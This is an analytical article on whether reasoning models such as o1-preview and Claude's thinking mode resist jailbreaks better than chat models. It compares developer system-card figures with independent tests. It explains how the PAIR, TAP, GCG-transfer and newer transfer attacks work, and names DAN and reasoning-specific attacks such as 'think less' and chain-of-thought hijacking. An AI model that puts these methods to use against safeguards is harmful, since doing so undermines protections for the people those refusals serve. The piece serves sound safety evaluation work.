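# Independent tests of whether reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than chat models

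## What the developers reported, and what would count as confirmation

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a language model produce content it was trained to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse requests such as those for help with a weapon or a phishing campaign. This training works well on plain requests but less well on disguised ones. People have disguised requests using role-play, simple ciphers and long runs of fake examples, and researchers know of jailbreaks for every leading model.

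Until late 2024, nearly all widely used models were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which start answering immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is working text, and then answers. Its developer trains it to do this by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of thought that lead to good results. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, and so is R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic put both behaviours into one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), the safety document Anthropic published with the model, describes a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. When it is on, Claude reasons at length before its final answer, up to a limit the user sets.

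OpenAI reported that its reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than its earlier chat models, and many people expected the same of Claude's thinking mode. This is plausible because a model that works through a disguised harmful request before answering has a chance to notice the disguise. But the developers' evidence is narrower than the claim that reasoning models in general resist jailbreaks better, and how much narrower depends on how the tests work.

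### How a jailbreak test works

A tester needs a list of harmful requests, an attack that disguises them, a limit on the number of tries (the query budget), and a human or automated judge to decide whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests, or of single attempts, for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer.

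The measured gap between two models depends heavily on whether the tester counts requests or attempts. Suppose one model gives in on 5% of attempts and another on 1%, and suppose the attempts are independent, which real ones are not quite. With one try per request, the first model fails five times as often. With 20 tries per request, the attacker breaks 64% of requests on the first model and 18% on the second. With 90 tries, the shares are 99% and 60%, so the fivefold gap has shrunk to less than twofold.

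Much of the outside testing takes its requests from two public sets. One is *HarmBench* (2024), which aimed to make results from different groups comparable and launched with 18 attack methods and 33 models. Its requests range from cybercrime to chemical and biological harm. Some are bare questions, and others come with a realistic context. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that such context tends to make jailbreaks more successful. The HarmBench judge is a language model trained to imitate human verdicts, and it agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does.

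The other set is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues' *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Its judge is a language model with a rubric, which marks whether the answer refuses and rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. The "empty jailbreaks" of the title are prompts that get past the refusal but yield only vague or useless text. A judge that looked only for refusals would count them as successes. Researchers still use the rubric, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces it almost word for word.

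### The attacks

The attack that takes the least effort is a fixed template, which is text that the tester wraps around each request. It needs one query per template. The wording stays the same even after a refusal, so developers can learn to detect it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested ten of the most successful templates from a public collection and found average success rates of 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4.

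Gradient-based suffixes come from a computer search that uses the target model's internal weights. The search looks for a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that makes a compliant answer likely when appended to the request. The strings usually look like gibberish. The best-known method, GCG, used about 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' setup. Outsiders do not have the weights of o1 or Claude, so they can only run GCG against those models as a transfer attack, preparing the suffix on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Of the suffixes that broke the open model Vicuna, 57% also broke GPT-3.5 but only 4% broke GPT-4.

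Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, an attack that doesn't need access to the target model's weights. One language model, the attacker, writes a disguised version of the request and sends it to the target, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker writes a new prompt using all the previous prompts, answers and scores. The target receives only the new prompt. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these streams with up to three attempts each, for at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 48% of 100 requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude 2. These rates probably underestimate PAIR's success, because the team chose a cautious judge that missed 47% of the answers human annotators had labelled as jailbreaks.

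TAP adds branching and pruning. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of a prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards those that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the best-scoring prompts go to the next round. PAIR corresponds to a single chain in this tree. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reported that TAP had a 94% success rate on GPT-4o, compared with 78% for the best earlier method, and used 60% fewer queries. Most of the gain in success rate came from branching. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate was 84% with branching and 48% without it, whereas removing pruning changed the success rate by at most 12 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of queries.

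Unlike fixed templates, PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to the target model's responses. A model can do very well against older templates and still fail against an attacker who uses its refusals to revise the prompt.

### Goodness@0.1

OpenAI reports StrongREJECT results as goodness@0.1, a score for which higher is safer, rather than as an ASR. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by an OpenAI team, gives the fullest definition. The test applies every jailbreak in the collection to each harmful request and grades the safety of each answer from 0 to 1. The score is the average grade of the worst 10% of answers to each request, averaged over all requests. It measures how safe the answers are against an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks work best on each request and picks one of those at random.

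Suppose there are 20 attack variants of one request, so goodness@0.1 averages the scores of the worst two answers. A chat model refuses 18 variants (goodness 1.0 each), gives a partly harmful answer to one (0.4) and a fully harmful answer to another (0.0). Its goodness@0.1 is (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2. A reasoning model refuses the same 18 and gives mostly harmless answers to the other two (0.8 and 0.6), so it scores 0.7. The plain averages over all 20 answers are 0.92 for the chat model and 0.97 for the reasoning model. The two models therefore differ by 0.5 on goodness@0.1 but by only 0.05 on the plain average.

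That is a defensible way to score, because real attackers look for a model's weaknesses. But a jump in goodness@0.1 can come from a handful of jailbreaks, and nobody can convert the score into an ASR without the underlying answers. OpenAI's version of the test in the compute study had 35 jailbreaks and 60 requests, so three or four answers per request decide the score.

### What OpenAI reported

The figures that outside testers most often set out to check come from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025). OpenAI ran GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on four sets of known jailbreaks, with these results (higher is safer):

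| Jailbreak set | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Public jailbreaks applied to OpenAI's standard harmful requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks by human testers, collected by Scale | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

OpenAI summarized these results as both reasoning models "improving upon GPT-4o", but the reported gain comes mostly from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with an unusual metric. On the other three sets, every model scored at least 0.95, and o1-mini scored slightly below GPT-4o on two of them. Those scores are too close to the maximum to show whether the models differ in robustness.

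The gain on that benchmark is large, with the shortfall from a perfect score falling by more than half, from 0.63 to 0.27. The gap between o1-mini and o3-mini is not meaningful, because with 60 requests a single request can move the score by up to 0.017. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, o3-mini answered as often as GPT-4o (0.88 for both) and o1-mini answered more often (0.95). The gain therefore did not come from blanket refusals, which would produce a perfect score on any jailbreak test.

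The full-size o1 did better still. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a goodness@0.1 of 0.87 for o1, against 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for GPT-4.5, a newer and much larger chat model. The GPT-4.5 result weakens the explanation that o1 improved simply because it was newer or bigger, since GPT-4.5 should then have scored higher than GPT-4o too.

Results against human attackers were more mixed. OpenAI put a near-final version of o3-mini into the Gray Swan Arena, a site where members of the public compete to jailbreak models. Average users succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, 3.7% against o1-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. The two small reasoning models had scored roughly twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, but here they did only slightly better than it, and only o1 stood out. An attack counted as a success only if it triggered OpenAI's moderation filter and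 also satisfied a second classifier. That strict rule may have lowered all the rates and narrowed the gaps between them.

In another exercise, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) saw anonymous answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini side by side and judged which was safer. Independent raters preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o 82.4% of the time, and o1 to GPT-4o equally often. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one model gave an answer that seemed unsafe, and it noted that not every query deserved a refusal. Because the preferences come from a selected set of hard cases, they support the ranking but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

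OpenAI then reused successful attacks from this kind of work as fixed test sets, and the results for GPT-4.5's release show that scores depend heavily on where the attacks come from. On prompts that red-teamers had developed against o3-mini, that model gave safe answers only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. Because people had tuned these prompts to o3-mini, it was bound to do badly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is about twice as safe. On a second set, which OpenAI built against its deep research tool, o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o, 61% to 40%. The same bias can favor reasoning models. The StrongREJECT jailbreaks come from social media and research papers, most of which predate reasoning models, so people had tuned them to chat models. That may explain part of the jump from 0.37 to 0.73, but there is no way to tell how much from OpenAI's figures.

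OpenAI's April 2025 *o3 and o4-mini System Card* omits the earlier comparison with a chat model, GPT-4o, from its text jailbreak results. It reports StrongREJECT scores of 0.97 for o3, 0.96 for o4-mini and 0.97 for o1, so the newer reasoning models matched o1. The score for o1 rose from 0.87 because the metric is now the share of answers that were not unsafe.

### Why reasoning might help

OpenAI's explanation has two parts. The first is a training method described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). In older methods, human or AI raters use the developer's safety rules to label good and bad answers, and the model has to infer the rules from those examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, adds the relevant rules to its prompts, and collects chains of thought that refer to them. It then removes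 the rules from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. A final round of reinforcement learning, with a reward model that is given the rules, improves the reasoning.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies it as an attempt to get round the rules, works through the policy and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing StrongREJECT jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions.

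The method complicates any comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, because the two models differ both in whether they reason and in what OpenAI taught them about its rules. If o1 resists more jailbreaks, the cause could be the reasoning, the safety training or the combination. OpenAI argues that it is the combination, since a model needs time to reason in order to apply rules it has memorised.

The other part of the explanation is that more reasoning helps by itself. Zaremba and colleagues tested this in January 2025 by varying only the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, with no extra training against the attacks. Most of the tasks were not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked-off part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times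 seven, so nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. The attacks included long runs of fake examples, an automated attacker with up to 25 tries, and direct optimisation of the model's numerical inputs, which no ordinary user could do. For an attack of given strength, the success rate mostly fell as reasoning increased, in many cases to near zero.

On actual jailbreaks, the o1-series models' goodness@0.1 on StrongREJECT rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning. Forty red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Replayed prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The averages are rough because each level had only 20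 successful prompts, but the lowest level is clearly the weakest.

Zaremba and colleagues report exceptions, including one that bears directly on outside tests. When an automated attacker could freely rephrase StrongREJECT's harmful requests, more reasoning gave the model almost no protection, and the attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. The team points out that the attacker usually began by removing the harmful intent. OpenAI's rules often allow the model to answer the question that remained, but the StrongREJECT judge compared the answer with the original request and marked it as harmful. The team may well be right that this reflects a mismatch between the judge and the rules rather than a failure of the model. But the team also describes this attacker as close in structure to PAIR, so an outside tester who runs PAIR with a similar judge could find little benefit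 from reasoning for the same reason.

Rewording the requests in the past tense also raised the success rate of an attack that uses many fake examples, from less than 5% with the original wording to as much as 25%. Extra reasoning did not seem to help the model resist. The team again judged many of the answers ambiguous.

The remaining exceptions are weaknesses specific to reasoning models. A "think less" attack prompts the model to cut its reasoning short, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. In what the team calls "nerd sniping", the model gets stuck in long, unproductive thought. Although more reasoning helps on average, attacks succeeded more often with the longest 5% of chains of thought than with chains of median length at all but the lowest reasoning setting.

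This study compares o1-preview and o1-mini with themselves at lower reasoning effort and includes no chat model. It therefore supports OpenAI's explanation for the gain over GPT-4o but doesn't measure that gain. Other researchers later repeated the comparison on open models.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's first published results did not support the idea that thinking helps. The company ran its single-turn and multi-turn safety tests, which included known jailbreak techniques, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off. It found that harmful final answers were about equally likely either way, but it published no jailbreak success rates for the two modes, so readers can't tell how large any difference was. It also noted anecdotal evidence that letting users read the model's reasoning may make jailbreaking easier.

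Numbers followed a few months later in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Anthropic used StrongREJECT, but in a form quite unlike OpenAI's. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training generated the jailbreaks from a range of techniques. The "best score" is the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak worked, and the "top 3 average" is the mean success rate of the three most effective techniques per request. Both are success rates, so lower is safer:

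| Model | Best score, thinking off | Best score, thinking on | Top 3 average, thinking off | Top 3 average, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.21% | 2.24% | 7.14% | 1.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.71% | 2.24% | 2.66% | 1.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.09% | 4.05% |

Thinking cut the best score by a factor of eight for Opus 4 and about three for the two Sonnet models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had earlier seen no difference. Both findings can be true because the earlier one covered a broad mix of malicious and borderline prompts, while the best score measures only whether the strongest of many jailbreaks gets through. Differences that disappear in an average can be large on that measure. The ratios are already smaller in the top 3 averages, at about two for both Sonnet models.

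The table also shows how much can change between model generations. Sonnet 4 with thinking off (6.71%) was harder to jailbreak than Sonnet 3.7 with thinking on (10.22%). Comparing Sonnet 4 with thinking on to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off shows a fourteenfold improvement, but reasoning can't account for all of it, because most of the improvement was already present in Sonnet 4 with thinking off.

Anthropic's other results by mode are for plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.92% of them with thinking off and 98.94% with it on. The later Opus 4.1 had 98.45% and 99.06%, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The direction is the same, but so few plain requests succeed in either mode that the results are weak evidence of how well either mode resists a determined attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4 could still be jailbroken with effort,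 including by the many-shot attack Anthropic itself had published and by attacks in which the user writes the start of the model's answer.

### What a confirmation needs

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the attacks, the scoring and the comparisons in all of these results, even where outsiders did the attacking. A confirmation therefore needs an outside tester, a known attack, a named baseline and a lower attack success rate against the reasoning model than against that baseline. An outside tester is needed because a developer may have trained its model on the test prompts or similar ones. The attack should be known so that others can check how strong it is and which models it was developed on. The success rates must come from the same requests, query budget and judge, and must differ by more than chance. With 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on each rate is about 10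 percentage points, and with 50 requests it is about 14.

Testers leave out the baseline more often than any other condition. If an attack succeeds on 70% of requests to o3-mini, that is a bad result for anyone who relies on the model, but it doesn't show whether o3-mini is the improvement OpenAI claimed. That depends on whether the same attack would have succeeded on 50% or 90% of requests to GPT-4o.

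Comparing a reasoning model with the same developer's earlier chat model, such as o1 with GPT-4o, shows whether customers who switched got a model that is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI published this comparison, so it is the one that can directly confirm or contradict the company's claim. It can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the newer model also had different training data and, with deliberative alignment, a different kind of safety training.

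Comparing a reasoning model with another developer's chat model, such as o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shows a buyer which product is harder to jailbreak. It is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because chat models differ so much. The PAIR attack succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2, and neither model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model could resist PAIR better than GPT-4 and worse than Claude 2 even if its chain of thought had no effect.

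The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to test the same model with thinking on and off. The weights and safety training are identical, so any difference comes from the thinking itself or from the way the developer implements the switch. But if learning to reason about safety rules also improves the answers a model gives without thinking, the measured difference understates the effect of that training.

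## o1-preview under PAIR and TAP: the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco tests, 2025

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, February 2025) reports an outside test that meets most of these conditions. The researchers ran PAIR and TAP against o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other chat models, using the same harmful requests for every model. The team came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought in 2024.

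The team ran PAIR and TAP to show that its own new attack was stronger, and the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o was a by-product. The team knew the older attacks well, because Hamed Hassani and George Pappas had helped create PAIR, and Paul Kassianik and Amin Karbasi had helped create TAP. But it had little reason to get the best possible results from them, since weak results for PAIR made the new attack look better. Any lack of effort would probably have lowered the success rates on both models, so it is a bigger concern for the absolute rates than for the gap between the models.

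### How the team ran the test

The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's standard set. An attack's success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of its prompts obtained a harmful answer. The HarmBench judge marked the answers first. Three jailbreaking experts then checked every answer the judge had marked as harmful, without knowing which attack had produced it. An answer counted as harmful only if all three agreed.

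In OpenAI's compute study, some attacks were falsely counted as successes because the attacker had softened the request. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw PAIR drift in the same way after a few refusals, but their human checks should have caught most of these cases. Nobody rechecked the answers that the judge had rated harmless, so the true success rates could be somewhat higher for every model.

The strength of PAIR and TAP also depends on the language model that writes the prompts. In its main experiments the team used Mixtral, which is more capable than Vicuna, the usual choice. Against one open model, Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate was 20% with Vicuna and 66% with Mixtral. Two groups that both report PAIR results may therefore have run attacks of very different strength.

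OpenAI served o1-preview with a moderation filter that sometimes blocked an answer. Because the filter behaved randomly, the team sent a blocked prompt up to three times before accepting the refusal. The paper mentions such a filter for o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro but not for GPT-4o, so some of the gap between the two OpenAI models may come from the filter rather than from o1-preview's training.

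Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and users could not set o1-preview's to zero. The same jailbreak prompt could therefore fail once and succeed the next time.

It is also not entirely clear which version of TAP the team ran. The paper calls it TAP-T, which in HarmBench means a transfer version, but it cites the original TAP and describes an ordinary tree search, so the label may not refer to the transfer version. If it does, the prompts were not adapted to o1-preview's refusals, and the 20% figure understates what TAP can do.

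### The gain over GPT-4o

The paper gives success rates, where lower is safer, but no margins of error. The ranges in this table are 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual plus-or-minus formula. They show which underlying rates are compatible with a result from 50 requests.

| Model | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 16% (8–29%) | 20% (11–33%) |
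| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% (11–33%) | 28% (17–42%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% (33–60%) | 50% (37–63%) |
| GPT-4o | 62% (48–74%) | 88% (76–94%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92% (81–97%) | 90% (79–96%) |
| Cygnet | 0% (0–7%) | 0% (0–7%) |

PAIR jailbroke GPT-4o on 31 of the 50 requests and o1-preview on 8. GPT-4o's jailbreak rate was 46 percentage points higher than o1-preview's (95% interval 27 to 60), or 3.9 times as high (2.0 to 7.6). TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on 44 requests and o1-preview on 10, a difference of 68 points (50 to 79) and a ratio of 4.4 (2.5 to 7.7).

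The gaps are too large to be explained by chance. The intervals treat the two models' results as independent samples, although both models faced the same 50 requests. A better calculation would require knowing which requests jailbroke each model, but the paper gives only totals. Even so, the gap over GPT-4o is large enough to be statistically significant no matter how many requests jailbroke both models.

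GPT-4o's 88% also looks believable, since it is close to the 94% that the earlier TAP paper reported for the same model on a different set of requests.

This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim in its plain form, since o1-preview was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o with these two attacks. The size of the gain is a little surprising, because the OpenAI compute study had found that more reasoning gave almost no protection against an automated attacker similar to PAIR.

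The two findings are compatible, since OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning within a model and the Pennsylvania and Cisco team compared two different models. o1-preview's advantage could come from safety training, or partly from the moderation filter, with little gain from extra reasoning. The human checks may also have removed softened requests that OpenAI's automated judge had counted as successes. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

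The source of the PAIR figure for o1-preview is unclear. The paper's results table lists a 16% success rate under PAIR, but one sentence in the paper cites OpenAI's o1 system card for a 16% rate. If the number came from OpenAI, it would not be an outside result. A citation error seems more likely, because the table presents the whole column as PAIR results. The TAP figure doesn't have this problem, and it shows the larger gain.

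The team did not test harmless requests, so the results do not show how much of o1-preview's resistance came from a general tendency to refuse, which would also affect legitimate users.

### No clear gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, did almost as well as o1-preview. PAIR succeeded on two more requests against Claude than against o1-preview, and TAP succeeded on four more. This gives o1-preview an advantage of 4 percentage points under PAIR (interval −11 to +19) and 8 under TAP (interval −9 to +24). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either model being safer or with no difference between them.

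Knowing which requests broke which model would not make the difference statistically significant. In the case most favorable to o1-preview, every request that broke it also broke Claude, and TAP would have produced four requests that broke only Claude and none that broke only o1-preview. If the models were equally robust, all four would still break the same model one time in eight.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also ran PAIR with DeepSeek R1 instead of Mixtral as the attacker, and this time the two models tied at 16%. The tie suggests that o1-preview's low rate under PAIR wasn't just the result of a weak attacker, though it doesn't prove that the two models are equally robust.

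A test would need far more requests, about 1,400 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 16% and 20%, if the samples are independent. HarmBench has 400 requests in total.

The chat models in the table range from 0% to over 90% under the same two attacks, and o1-preview falls inside that range. The most resistant model is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with special safety training and a strict filter. GPT-4o, the baseline for OpenAI's claim, is one of the easiest to jailbreak.

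FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found a similar pattern without a jailbreak. For *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, it took questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, and turned them into direct requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with less than 15%.

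o1 wasn't refusing out of ignorance. It and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. FAR.AI calls the exercise a proof of concept and not a formal safety evaluation.

A model that refuses direct requests may still comply with disguised ones. Gemini refused most of FAR.AI's chemistry requests, as o1 did, but PAIR jailbroke Gemini on 46% of the HarmBench requests and o1-preview on only 16%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different requests. Still, FAR.AI's result is better evidence that GPT-4o was unusually willing to comply than that o1 is unusually hard to jailbreak.

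### A stronger attack narrows the gap

PAIR and TAP work from the target's answers, so an attacker learns little from a run of refusals about which prompt came closest to working. Sabbaghi and colleagues built a new attack that measures how likely a model is to begin a compliant answer, which is a finer signal. A language model compares the more and less promising prompts and describes how they differ, and that description guides the next round.

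The signal requires the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for o1-preview, so the team ran the attack by transfer, using prompts prepared on open models.

It ran the transfer in several ways. In the weakest version it sent the target only the most promising prompt for each request. In the stronger versions it sent every prompt that the search had produced, which comes to 240 per request at the paper's default settings. It prepared the prompts either on one of three open models or on all three together. Ranges in the table cover the three open models:

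| Model | TAP | One prompt, prepared on one model | All prompts, prepared on one model | All prompts, prepared on three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 20% | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |

The full attack broke o1-preview on 28 of the 50 requests, almost three times as many as TAP, but did no better than TAP on GPT-4o. So o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o fell to 30 points (12 to 45), and the ratio fell to 1.5 (1.2 to 2.0). The gain is still real, but a customer who relied on the TAP result would have expected one more than twice as large.

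The gap may have narrowed partly because the success rate against GPT-4o had almost no room to rise. We can roughly correct for this by estimating the success rate per attempt, assuming that attempts were independent, requests were equally hard and both models faced the same number of tries. On those assumptions, an attempt on GPT-4o was about 5.5 times as likely to succeed as one on o1-preview under PAIR, 9.5 times under TAP and 2.4 times under the new attack. The assumptions are crude, but the gap is still smallest under the new attack.

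PAIR's default limit of 90 tries may also have played a part, though more tries alone would probably not have helped it much. When the team extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15 against another open model, Llama 2 7B, it found only two more jailbreaks. o1-preview's advantage was largest against attacks that stop finding new weaknesses early, which are an easier test of a model than attacks that keep finding them.

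The order of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reversed, with Claude now 20 points safer. The interval runs from just above 0 to 37, so this comparison is borderline on its own. Other versions of the attack give it some support, since attacks succeeded more often against o1-preview in six of the seven combinations the team tried. But those combinations reuse the same requests and overlapping sets of prompts, so they are far from seven independent tests.

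The overall ranking of Claude and o1-preview also depends partly on which 50 requests the test included. The paper reports that Claude was more resistant than the other models in every HarmBench category except computer intrusion, where o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did better. A test with more computer intrusion requests would have favored o1-preview.

The same attack succeeded on all 50 requests against DeepSeek R1, which is also a reasoning model. Writing a chain of thought is therefore not enough to protect a model, regardless of how R1 compares with DeepSeek's own chat model.

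Later attacks written specifically for reasoning models have succeeded even more often. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 94% to 100% on HarmBench against four newer models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Was it 26% or 56%?

The paper gives 56% for o1-preview, but news outlets reported a figure of 26% from a chart that Cisco published on 31 January 2025, three days before the paper appeared. The chart was in a post about the security of DeepSeek R1 by some of the same researchers. In the post, Cisco described testing each model by running an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 HarmBench requests.

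The most complete list is in ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*. Apart from its figure for Claude, it matches the paper's strongest transfer attack on every model except o1-preview:

| Model | Cisco's chart, as reported | Paper, strongest transfer attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% |
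| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% (26% in ITPro) | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 56% |

ITPro's figure of 26% for Claude is almost certainly a mistake. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%, a range that excludes 26%.

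ITPro's category figures also suggest an overall rate of 36% rather than 26%. It reports that attacks on Claude succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and on an average of 26.24% in the other categories, which can hardly combine to 26% overall. The figures fit 36% if eight of the 50 requests were about cybercrime, with seven successes among those eight and 11 among the other 42, for a total of 18.

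The outlets agree on 26% for o1-preview, so no such mix-up explains that result. Dyos (2025) gives the same figure in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*. Cisco used an algorithm to try to make the model comply with 50 harmful requests, but Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts. Capacity Media and SecurityWeek both attributed the result to o1, the later and more robust model, instead of o1-preview.

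The figures for the other five models match exactly, so the post and the paper very likely report the same experiment. This rules out a different sample of requests or a stricter judge, since either would have changed the other models' figures too. It also rules out a new rule about resending blocked prompts, which would have changed the figure for at least Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a similar filter. Nobody copied 26% from the wrong column either, because no version of the attack in the paper has that rate for o1-preview.

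Randomness in o1-preview's answers could account for some of the change. Cisco stated that it had sampled the target models at temperature 0, but according to the paper this was impossible for o1, so a rerun could have given a different result. Randomness alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 13 broken requests to 28, however, especially since each request had many chances to succeed in both runs.

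A more natural guess is that the January figure came from an incomplete run. Sending 240 prompts for each of 50 requests takes 12,000 queries per model. Cisco put the cost of its whole assessment at less than $50, which would not have paid for a full run on o1-preview at OpenAI's prices. If the researchers tried only some of the prompts at first and the rest later, the number of broken requests could only go up. But Cisco did not publish how many prompts it sent to o1-preview, and the $50 may refer to the test of R1 alone. A typing error is also possible, because the two figures differ by a single digit.

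Later publications don't resolve the discrepancy between the two o1-preview figures. In its threat roundup for February, Cisco (2025) described the paper as expanding on the earlier post but didn't mention that the o1-preview figure had changed. Sabbaghi and colleagues presented the paper in July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The conference version keeps the 56% figure and doesn't mention 26%.

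The conclusion depends on which figure is used. With 26%, o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o under the stronger attack would be 60 points, in line with the PAIR and TAP results, and o1-preview would be nominally safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 points. With 56%, the gain is only 30 points, and Claude does better than o1-preview.

The 56% figure deserves more weight than the 26% figure because the researchers described the method behind it, reported it in several places in the paper, and kept it in the conference version five months later. Anyone who cites 26% as an independent measurement of o1-preview's robustness is using a number that the researchers seem to have replaced.

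## o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in commercial audits with fixed prompts, 2025

In 2025, two companies that sell AI governance and security products tested reasoning models by sending every model the same fixed list of prompts and counting the unsafe answers. They didn't use adaptive attacks such as PAIR and TAP. This kind of test is cheap and quick to repeat when a new model comes out. In one company's audits, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both got perfect scores, but a chat model's score was nearly perfect too.

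### Thirty-seven known jailbreaks

Holistic AI, a London company that sells a platform for auditing AI models, published four audits between 5 February and 14 March 2025, according to its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*. The first, *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*, compared R1 with o1. The others covered xAI's Grok-3, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then GPT-4.5.

Each audit used 37 jailbreak prompts, including well-known ones such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which tells the model to act as an AI without rules. Another 200 prompts contained no jailbreak. Half of these asked for something harmful, and half were harmless questions on the same topics. Holistic AI's link for the 200 prompts leads to *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, two Swiss universities and Sony AI. Holistic AI mistakenly credits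 the prompts to Cornell University, probably because Cornell runs the preprint server that hosts the paper.

A language model first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and human experts then checked the labels. Holistic AI ran Claude in thinking mode with a budget of 16,000 tokens for a fair comparison with o1 and R1. It ran Grok-3 in "Think" mode for the same reason, according to its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*. Grok-3 had no public API yet, so Holistic AI tested it with only the 37 jailbreaks.

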